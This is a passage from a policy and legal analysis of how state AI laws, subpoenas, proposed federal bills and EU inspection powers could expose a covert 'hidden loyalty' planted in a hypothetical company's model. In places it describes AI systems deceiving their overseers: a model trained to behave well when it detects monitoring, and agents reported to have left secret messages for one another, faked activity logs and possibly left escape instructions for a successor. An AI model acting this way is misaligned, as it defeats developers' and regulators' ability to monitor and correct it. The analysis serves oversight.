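| Published documents | Framework; report on each new or substantially modified model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report |
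| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Same New York office, within 72 hours | Same Illinois agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours |
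| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement of ownership | No | Every two years, or after a material change | Every year, or after a material change |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. Even the combined penalties for several violations would probably be small for a company of that size. New York originally set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, but lowered them in 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

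### New York's ownership list and Illinois's audit

The amended RAISE Act, as passed by the New York State Legislature, requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to list holders of 50% or more. Illinois has the same rule.

An ownership list might help examiners search for hidden loyalties by giving them some names to try, since Lamerton and Roger's questioning worked only when the examiners knew the beneficiary. The list would not help if the beneficiary was a foreign state or a minor investor.

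New York's new office can also adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, it might ask developers to report who can alter a released model's weights. The office has not yet begun this work under the Act, and a developer could challenge a rule that went beyond catastrophic risk.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. In May 2026 the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. California considered annual audits in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

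Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises.

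The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its duties on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls in detail. At Bellwater, an auditor could reasonably ask how the company prevents insiders from making unauthorized changes to weights. If the auditor then compared the log of training runs with the data inventory, the late run would be easy to spot.

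A less thorough auditor might only read the company's security policy and interview the people responsible for it. The law doesn't require auditors to test the model for covert behavior, and Bellwater would choose and pay the auditor. The state would receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and the audit provisions give officials no right to see the full version. Even so, an outsider with a legal right to the relevant records would have a better chance of finding the late run than someone who read only Bellwater's published reports.

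### Whether a behavior the developer ordered counts

Most of the duties depend on what the laws mean by "catastrophic risk". In SB 53, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute to" a disaster in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in the value of shares does not count. The model must also do one of the following:

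- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Bellwater's slanted advice almost certainly falls outside this definition. It doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and it isn't a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. The closest listed crime is theft, which includes "theft by false pretense". Prosecutors would have to argue that the model cheated a government out of more than $1 billion in one incident, even though its facts were accurate and an official made the final decision. The official's role would also make it harder to show that the model acted without human oversight.

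The third condition gives the state a slightly better argument. If Bellwater's leadership ordered the behavior, the model does not evade the developer's control. But the definition also covers evading the user's control, and an official who asks for balanced advice and receives slanted advice has arguably lost some control over the model. This argument probably fails too, because the state would still have to show a risk of mass casualties or huge property losses.

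The definition can cover some behavior that a developer orders. The weapons condition has no requirement about who controls the model, so it could cover a model secretly trained to help a favored group make a nerve agent. If Bellwater's leaders had instead trained the model to attack a rival's data centers whenever it gained access to them, humans would have ordered the attacks in advance, but nobody would supervise the model as it carried them out. A court could well find that the attacks lacked meaningful human oversight.

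If an executive personally directed each attack, however, the company could argue that the model was under human supervision throughout. The second condition would then not apply, even though the leadership would be more directly responsible. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a loyalty that a federal agency had lawfully commissioned.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower still. It covers four kinds of event, three of which require harm that has already happened. Those three are unauthorized access to, or modification or removal of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Bellwater's late run modified the weights, but the chief executive approved it. If one engineer had done it alone, the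 change would have been unauthorized, but Bellwater would have to report it only if someone was hurt.

The fourth kind does not require an injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. The deception must occur outside any test designed to produce it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

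A developer could arguably be deceived by a behavior that some of its own people ordered, because "frontier developer" here means the company, and most people at Bellwater know nothing about the loyalty. If the four had also trained the model to behave well whenever it detected the safety team's monitoring software, the state could argue that the model was deceiving the company. Bellwater would reply that a chief executive's decisions are normally the company's own. The state's argument would be stronger if a junior engineer had acted alone. In either case, the state would have to show an increased catastrophic risk.

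California's 15-day deadline also causes difficulty because it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. The honest employees who would report a planted behavior may never find out about it, even though the people who planted it knew from the start. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This might make it harder for a company to delay by saying it was still investigating, but it doesn't widen the definition of an incident, which is the same in all three states.

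The definitions work better for covert behavior that nobody intended. If a model learned during training to hide unauthorized hacking from its developer's monitoring, the safety team would have good reason to report the behavior and no reason to protect it, but would first have to detect it.

### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it could apply to a letter to state officials or an answer to an auditor. New York and Illinois have the same ban.

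The part about catastrophic risk is little help in the Bellwater case. If Bellwater wrote that its model posed a low catastrophic risk, the statement could be true despite the hidden loyalty, because biased policy advice does not create that kind of risk. A more specific claim, such as "we found no hidden objectives in this model", would be false, but the state would still have to show that the claim was about managing catastrophic risk. That would be easier if it appeared in a chapter on that subject.

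The framework provisions are more promising. Suppose Bellwater's framework required two teams to approve every change to a model's weights and the company to record every training dataset. The late run would have broken both requirements. The state could seek a penalty for failing to follow the framework, without showing that the hidden loyalty was itself a catastrophic risk. If Bellwater had also said that it followed its framework, that statement would be false.

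A framework is easier to enforce if the company writes it precisely. A promise to use "appropriate internal controls", for example, would be much harder to enforce than a rule requiring two approvals. Bellwater's leaders could approve a vague framework, or change a strict one before the late run, though they would have to publish and justify a material change. A specific framework is useful even if the people who wrote it know nothing about a covert behavior, because whoever plants that behavior may have to break a rule to do so.

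Bellwater could also rely on an exception for statements that were "made in good faith" and reasonable in the circumstances. Its safety team believed what it wrote, but the chief executive knew it was false, and the law does not specify whose good faith counts. The state's argument seems stronger, since a company could otherwise avoid liability by keeping the people who write its reports uninformed. If a single engineer had hidden the run from everyone else, the company would have a much better defense.

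All of this assumes the state already has evidence of the late run. An attorney general with only Bellwater's framework and transparency report would see no contradiction between them.

### Enforcement so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, summarized the law's basic requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce a case.

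The Midas Project could make this allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and information about the model. An outsider could compare the two without access to the company.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face break-in of that July. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory incident report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

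Arnold and Llerena had been more cautious in July. They thought only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could apply. It was not yet clear whether the agents had hidden their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of a disaster that could kill dozens of people.

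In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. This evidence looks much more like the use of "deceptive techniques" to avoid monitoring than what the public knew in July. The question of increased catastrophic risk remained open, but the state's 10 August statement may not be final.

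The investigation also showed the limits of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI restricted the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore describe much of what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. Even so, SB 53 would have required far less detail in an incident report than the researchers published.

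Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents every year, starting in January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public count of reports and no known penalty under the law.

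Attorneys general have nevertheless investigated the Hugging Face incident. California's Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office did not say in the announcement that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had announced its own subpoena on 24 August, although Alabama has no frontier AI law.

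California may change its rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, and in December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). Arnold and Llerena recommend that states require reports of unexpected behavior and security failures before serious harm occurs, and give officials investigative powers to follow up on them. Wider reporting duties would probably reveal more accidental covert behavior, but the investigative powers would matter more for uncovering a loyalty that a company's leaders are hiding.

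## Subpoenas and proposed federal powers in the United States

Officials can usually subpoena documents, objects or sworn testimony without a judge's approval, but a company that refuses normally faces punishment only after a court orders it to comply. The main kinds of subpoena don't depend on an AI law. This helps in a case like Bellwater's, because slanted advice to officials looks more like ordinary fraud against a customer than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 mainly covers.

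| Tool | Who can issue it | Grounds needed | What it can obtain | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California investigative subpoena | Attorney general | A subject within the office's authority | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | Court order, then contempt |
| New York investigative subpoena | Attorney general | Some factual basis for suspecting repeated fraud or illegality | Documents and testimony | Court order, then contempt |
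| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order under section 6(b) | The commission, by vote | None; a general study is enough | Written reports and answers | Court order; daily penalties |
| FTC civil investigative demand | A commissioner, under a resolution of the commission | Reason to believe the recipient has material relevant to a possible violation | Documents, data, objects, written answers, testimony | Court order, then contempt |
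| Congressional subpoena | A committee or its chair, depending on its rules | A legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | Criminal referral or a civil lawsuit |
| Federal grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors, in the grand jury's name | A possible crime | Documents, data, objects, testimony | Contempt, including jail for individuals |

### State attorneys general

California's attorney general has this power under sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court required only that the agency be allowed to investigate the subject, that the demand be reasonably specific and that the information be relevant. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone probably broke the law, so the office could investigate whether Bellwater had misled its government customers or ignored its own safety framework even if it had fairly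 little evidence.

New York's equivalent, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, covers repeated or persistent fraud in business, and its definition of fraud includes concealment. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the state's highest court required some factual basis for an investigation but presumed that the attorney general was acting in good faith. If Bellwater had sold its model to New York agencies as an impartial adviser, a few slanted answers about procurement might be enough to open an investigation.

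A company can delay compliance for years by challenging a demand in court. In April 2016, the Massachusetts attorney general sent ExxonMobil a similar demand for records about climate change. The state's highest court upheld the demand two years later, and in January 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal.

### The FTC and the Justice Department

The FTC enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots. It could use the same power to ask frontier developers for a list of every training run on a released model, much as the EU's AI Office could. The White House budget office must normally approve identical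 questions sent to ten or more companies, but few companies train frontier models, so the FTC could stay below that number.

The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate suspected violations. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023, with questions about how the company trained and tested its models. A recipient has at most 20 days to ask the commission to cancel or narrow a demand, and the commission has 40 days to decide under its rules. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, which can add months, or longer with an appeal.

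The Justice Department can issue similar demands under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government. This power may fit Bellwater's case best, since federal officials use its model. The department would need reason to think that Bellwater had obtained payment by misrepresenting what it sold.

### Congressional committees

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena without suspecting a violation, but the subject has to be one on which Congress could legislate. In the House, most committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while many Senate committees require a vote or the consent of the senior minority member. A company usually can't sue to block a subpoena in advance, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Constitution protects legitimate committee inquiries from such lawsuits.

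Enforcement is weaker. The full House or Senate can refer a refusal to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison, but in practice the department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also sue. In October 2015, one of its subcommittees subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, for records on how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. The Senate authorized a lawsuit in March 2016, and in August a judge ordered the executive to comply.

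### Grand juries

A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. Federal prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that judges must reject a relevance objection to such a subpoena unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material will help the investigation.

Grand juries are particularly useful against a suspected developer because they can question individuals. Prosecutors could call Bellwater's data engineer and the tester, whom the EU's AI Office has no power to interview. They could also obtain an order requiring a witness to testify, in exchange for a promise not to use the testimony against that witness. If the witness still refuses, a judge can jail them for up to 18 months. Grand jury secrecy binds the jurors and prosecutors but generally not the witnesses, so the data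 engineer could tell colleagues about the questions.

Challenges tend to be quicker than in agency cases. If a judge rejects a company's objection, the company usually can't appeal until it has disobeyed the subpoena and been held in contempt. Appeals courts must decide a jailed witness's appeal within 30 days.

To begin, though, prosecutors need some reason to suspect a crime such as wire fraud. They would also have to know that the data engineer and the tester had something to tell them.

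### Whether a subpoena could obtain the weights

No American court appears to have ruled on an investigator's demand for a frontier model's weights. The legal wording is probably broad enough to cover weights. The FTC Act covers data stored in any medium, the federal rule for grand jury subpoenas mentions "data", and California's statute covers "tangible things" as well as almost any kind of recorded information.

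A judge might still prefer officials to examine the model at the company. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on secured computers that OpenAI provided. An attorney general who received the weights would need expensive hardware to run them and strong security to protect them.

A subpoena also obtains only what already exists, so it is better suited to getting Bellwater's records and testimony from the people who know about them. It wouldn't normally require Bellwater to build a connection for testers or run experiments, both of which the EU's evaluation rules make easier.

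### What a company can refuse

The leading case on relevance is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the FTC had required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. It compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate merely to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. As in the EU, a demand for the records of every training run on a released model would probably meet this test, but a demand for every staff message probably would not.

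The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but it does not protect companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court required the president and sole shareholder of two companies to produce their records, even if doing so might incriminate him. Bellwater's chief executive could therefore refuse to testify but would have to hand over the company's log. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a company must also find someone who can answer written questions on its behalf without self-incrimination. Investigators could ask Bellwater why it ran the late training, which a company might be able to refuse to answer under EU law.

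The screenshots on one engineer's personal phone are a harder case. If they count as company records that he holds as an employee, *Braswell* obliges him to produce them. If they are personal, he may be able to refuse, because by handing them over he would admit that they exist and that he had them. Prosecutors could then offer him immunity for the act of producing them.

Legal privilege is broader in the United States than in the EU. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), it covers confidential communications between employees and a company's lawyers, including in-house lawyers, made to obtain legal advice. A memo from Bellwater's general counsel about the tester's complaint would probably be privileged, although the complaint itself would not. Privilege doesn't cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit or hide a crime. Congressional committees do not regard attorney-client privilege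 as binding on them, though they often respect it.

Calling something a trade secret does not defeat a subpoena. The Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege, and courts usually protect them by limiting who may see them. In California, an official who wrongly reveals private business information from an investigation commits a misdemeanor.

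A developer might also object that its choices about a model's answers are protected speech. This objection would probably not stop a fraud investigation, since the Supreme Court allowed questions about a broadcaster's editorial decisions in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979). It is stronger when officials seem to be punishing a critic. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for a media watchdog's records because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An administration could misuse these powers against an AI company whose politics it disliked, so judges need some discretion to block such demands.

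### The duty to preserve evidence

American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. Lawyers then send staff a notice, called a litigation hold, telling them not to delete it. If a company loses electronic records after that point, a court can order remedies. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company. Judges can also order preservation directly. In May 2025, the judge handling discovery in the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

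Under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, anyone who destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, as long as the person acted with one in mind. California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to destroy evidence knowing that it is about to be used in an authorized investigation. These penalties fall on individuals, so they might deter Bellwater's leaders more than a fine on the company would.

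But these duties don't cover the long period before a company has reason to expect an inquiry. Developers save many copies of a model during training and may delete old ones to free storage. If Bellwater routinely deleted the copy from before the late run during that period, it would probably break no law. The messages that disappear after a week raise the same problem. An early letter asking the company to preserve all training records would therefore be valuable, even if officials weren't ready to say what they suspected.

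### Demands on AI companies in 2026 and the new Congress

Most of the known demands in 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in. California and Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, but members of Congress could only request answers. Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) reports that House Democrats sent the company 23 questions in August, due by the 24th, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two letters, signed by 51 members, that pressed both companies for explanations and called for hearings. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not put anyone under oath without help from the Republican leadership.

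*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites a post from Representative Pat Ryan's account describing OpenAI as "refusing to tell" members of Congress who had asked about other incidents. Koch and two co-authors wrote the commentary; they support AI whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI. The public later learned of break-ins involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. A refusal to answer the members would have been lawful, because members of Congress who write on their own behalf have no power to compel an answer.

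That changes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the committees' subpoena powers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised. Many of the latest statements concern Nvidia and export controls on its chips rather than the behavior of AI models. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker of the House, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company.

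The new chairs could put the unanswered August questions in a subpoena. Enforcement would remain uncertain because Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute a company for contempt, though either chamber could sue. Committees are also likely to pursue incidents the public already knows about, so they would have little reason to ask about Bellwater unless a witness came forward. If one did, an AI company's executives would have to say under oath, in public, who had approved a particular training run.

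### Federal bills and their effect on state law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, contains the strongest information power of the main federal proposals. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply the code, training data, weights and training details that the program needed. They could not deploy a model without complying, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. A year of violations would cost a company with annual revenue of $10 billion at least 3.65% of that revenue, slightly more than the EU's maximum fine.

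The bill would suit a search for covert behavior quite well. It names training data, which the EU's rules on model access don't mention, and the harms it covers include scheming by a model and the erosion of civil liberties. The department could compare Bellwater's training data with its inventory before anyone suspected the company. But the developer would still choose which files to send, and a government store of frontier weights would be an attractive target for spies.

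The Great American AI Act is a broader discussion draft from Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would require frontier developers to meet transparency requirements and report critical safety incidents, and would provide for independent verification organizations. It would also protect employees who report concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider these protections a useful but incomplete start in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

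The most disputed part is a three-year preemption clause. Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the clause could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but would not displace state laws of general applicability or apply after a model is deployed.

State subpoena and fraud statutes would probably survive preemption because they apply to every kind of business. California could still investigate whether Bellwater had deceived its customers, but it might lose the power to enforce SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and internal-use summaries. It would then have one less reason to investigate and fewer written claims to check. Illinois's audits might never begin. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks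 it would do more harm than good because it preempts state law. That seems right for covert behavior unless the federal government gained investigative powers at least as strong as those the states lost.

None of these proposals is law. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but an order can't override those laws by itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats plan comprehensive AI legislation in 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any such bill, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

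### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argued for federal rules and recommended independent evaluation of frontier developers. It also proposed "surgical" preemption of state rules, limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers.

A draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulates a bill to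 show what it is asking for (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out a stronger position, which he called "an early outline" of legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model each time they began to train it or deploy it internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models and could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Amodei would also require companies to admit embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI can improve itself and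 how quickly the whole industry advances.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. State attorneys general would then keep their present powers. The outline would also cover unreleased models.

The outline would do less to address a hidden loyalty. Its mandatory tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and Bellwater's slanted advice does not clearly fall under any of these. The company would also write its own risk assessments. Embedded evaluators might find the late run if they could read the logs.

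### The White House Accord

The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, by contrast, relies on companies to check themselves. By 31 December 2026, each of the six signatories is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A company that misses a date faces no legal penalty.

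In the arrangement Mascellino describes, the auditors report to the board committee and need not give the government their findings. This could still help at Bellwater, because the board knows nothing about the loyalty and would hear from someone other than the chief executive. An attorney general or a grand jury could also subpoena the auditors' reports. If a company publicly promised to follow the Accord and then ignored it, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive.

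*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's text leaves open turning its measures into law later.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Terry reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

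Critics who want more regulation share the suspicion. Responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejected Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

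The charge has some merit. A large company can afford licensed testers and permanent evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a leading company benefits if the law slows everyone behind it. The charge is most persuasive against the leaked draft, if that bill would have weakened existing ways to stop a dangerous model, and less so against information powers, which would expose Anthropic's own records first. Congress could reduce the risk of favoring large companies by giving investigators a general power to demand records and question staff, and letting them, rather than the companies, decide which behaviors to look for.

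## Unannounced inspection

A written demand gives a company time to prepare. Bellwater's leadership could use the days before the deadline to add the restricted dataset to the inventory under a harmless description, delete the log of the late training run and agree on what to say about it. Officials who arrive without notice see the records as staff left them that morning, and can question the data engineer before anyone has suggested an answer.

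Unannounced inspections are most useful when the developer itself is under suspicion. If nobody at the company knows about a covert behavior, nobody has a reason to tamper with the records before a visit. Unannounced inspections also can't recover records that have already been deleted. The four people behind Bellwater's loyalty use an app that deletes messages after a week, so inspectors would find at most the last seven days of messages.

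### The AI Office's new power of entry

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let officials request information and access to a general-purpose model, but not enter a company.

EU product law goes further by letting national authorities carry out "unannounced on-site inspections", enter business premises and buy samples under a cover identity (Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, consolidated text from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, 2024). The European Commission's *Article 74* page shows that AI systems count as products under these rules. An AI system here means a finished application, such as a chatbot, not the model inside it.

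The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office the same powers over some of these systems. Under the new Article 75, published on EUR-Lex, the office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise systems in certain areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the powers from 2 August 2026. Bellwater sells an assistant built on its own model, so the AI Office can inspect the company without notice.

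Inspectors may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms or records. If the company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* described the inspection powers in the member states' draft as comparable to those in competition law. A company that defies an inspection decision risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €1.4 million.

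The AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it can inspect before then. However, product law gives companies at least ten working days to comment before any "measure, decision or order", except in urgent cases, and the amended AI Act extends this right to AI companies with the necessary adjustments. A company might argue that an inspection decision is such an order, so it must receive advance notice. A court would probably disagree, because this reading would make unannounced inspections impossible in most cases.

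### What inspectors could find at Bellwater

The main limit on inspections is geographic. The AI Office may enter only premises in the EU, and Bellwater trained its model in San Francisco. The older product regulation mentions "any premises", but a recital in the amendment says the office may not use a general power to avoid the limits of a more specific one. Even without that limit, European officials would need American permission to search an office in California.

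Suppose Bellwater has a sales office in Dublin. Inspectors there might find contracts with European governments, or complaints from customers about one-sided advice. They could ask staff to open any company system available from their desks, but salespeople probably can't open training logs. The Act also allows remote inspections, so the AI Office could try to have the engineers in San Francisco display the logs on a shared screen, although it is unclear whether the power extends to servers outside the EU.

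The AI Office also has to connect an inspection to a duty that applies to the AI system. The duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, don't begin until December 2027, and policy advice probably isn't a high-risk use. Article 74's right to full access to training datasets also covers only high-risk systems, though inspectors on site can examine any data relevant to their task.

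Article 5 offers a better ground because it already bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. A system that left risks out of its advice in order to win a contract for Bellwater might fall under the ban if the advice seriously harmed a government. But the word "purposefully" makes the ban a poor fit for behavior that nobody intended.

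Systems still in development are harder to inspect because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amendment left this exemption unchanged.

Two other powers could help more than entry. The AI Office can order a company to keep all data and documents the office needs to assess compliance, which Article 91 doesn't provide for. An early order would make it riskier for Bellwater to delete the model copy from before the late run. The office can also buy access to the assistant under a cover identity. If it posed as a government department with a question about Bellwater, it would create the situation that triggers the loyalty.

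### Competition and platform inspections

The Commission has carried out surprise inspections in competition cases for decades. Under Regulation 1/2003, its officials can enter a company's premises and, with a judge's approval, the homes of directors and staff. Inspections under the AI Act cover only business premises, so inspectors could not search an engineer's home for evidence such as screenshots on a phone.

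Companies sometimes try to obstruct inspections. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 for a broken seal on a room where inspectors had stored documents overnight. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor after learning of an inspection. Bellwater's leaders could delete messages before inspectors got from reception to a meeting room.

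The courts have set limits that would probably apply to AI inspections. The Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it inspects a company. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), officials were told before the first visit about a separate suspicion that the visit did not cover, and then found documents about it. The Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions as a result. The AI Office should therefore not inspect Bellwater's assistant as a pretext for investigating something else. In *Nexans v Commission* (2020), though, the court let officials copy data and continue searching it in Brussels, which would be useful for training logs too long to read in a day.

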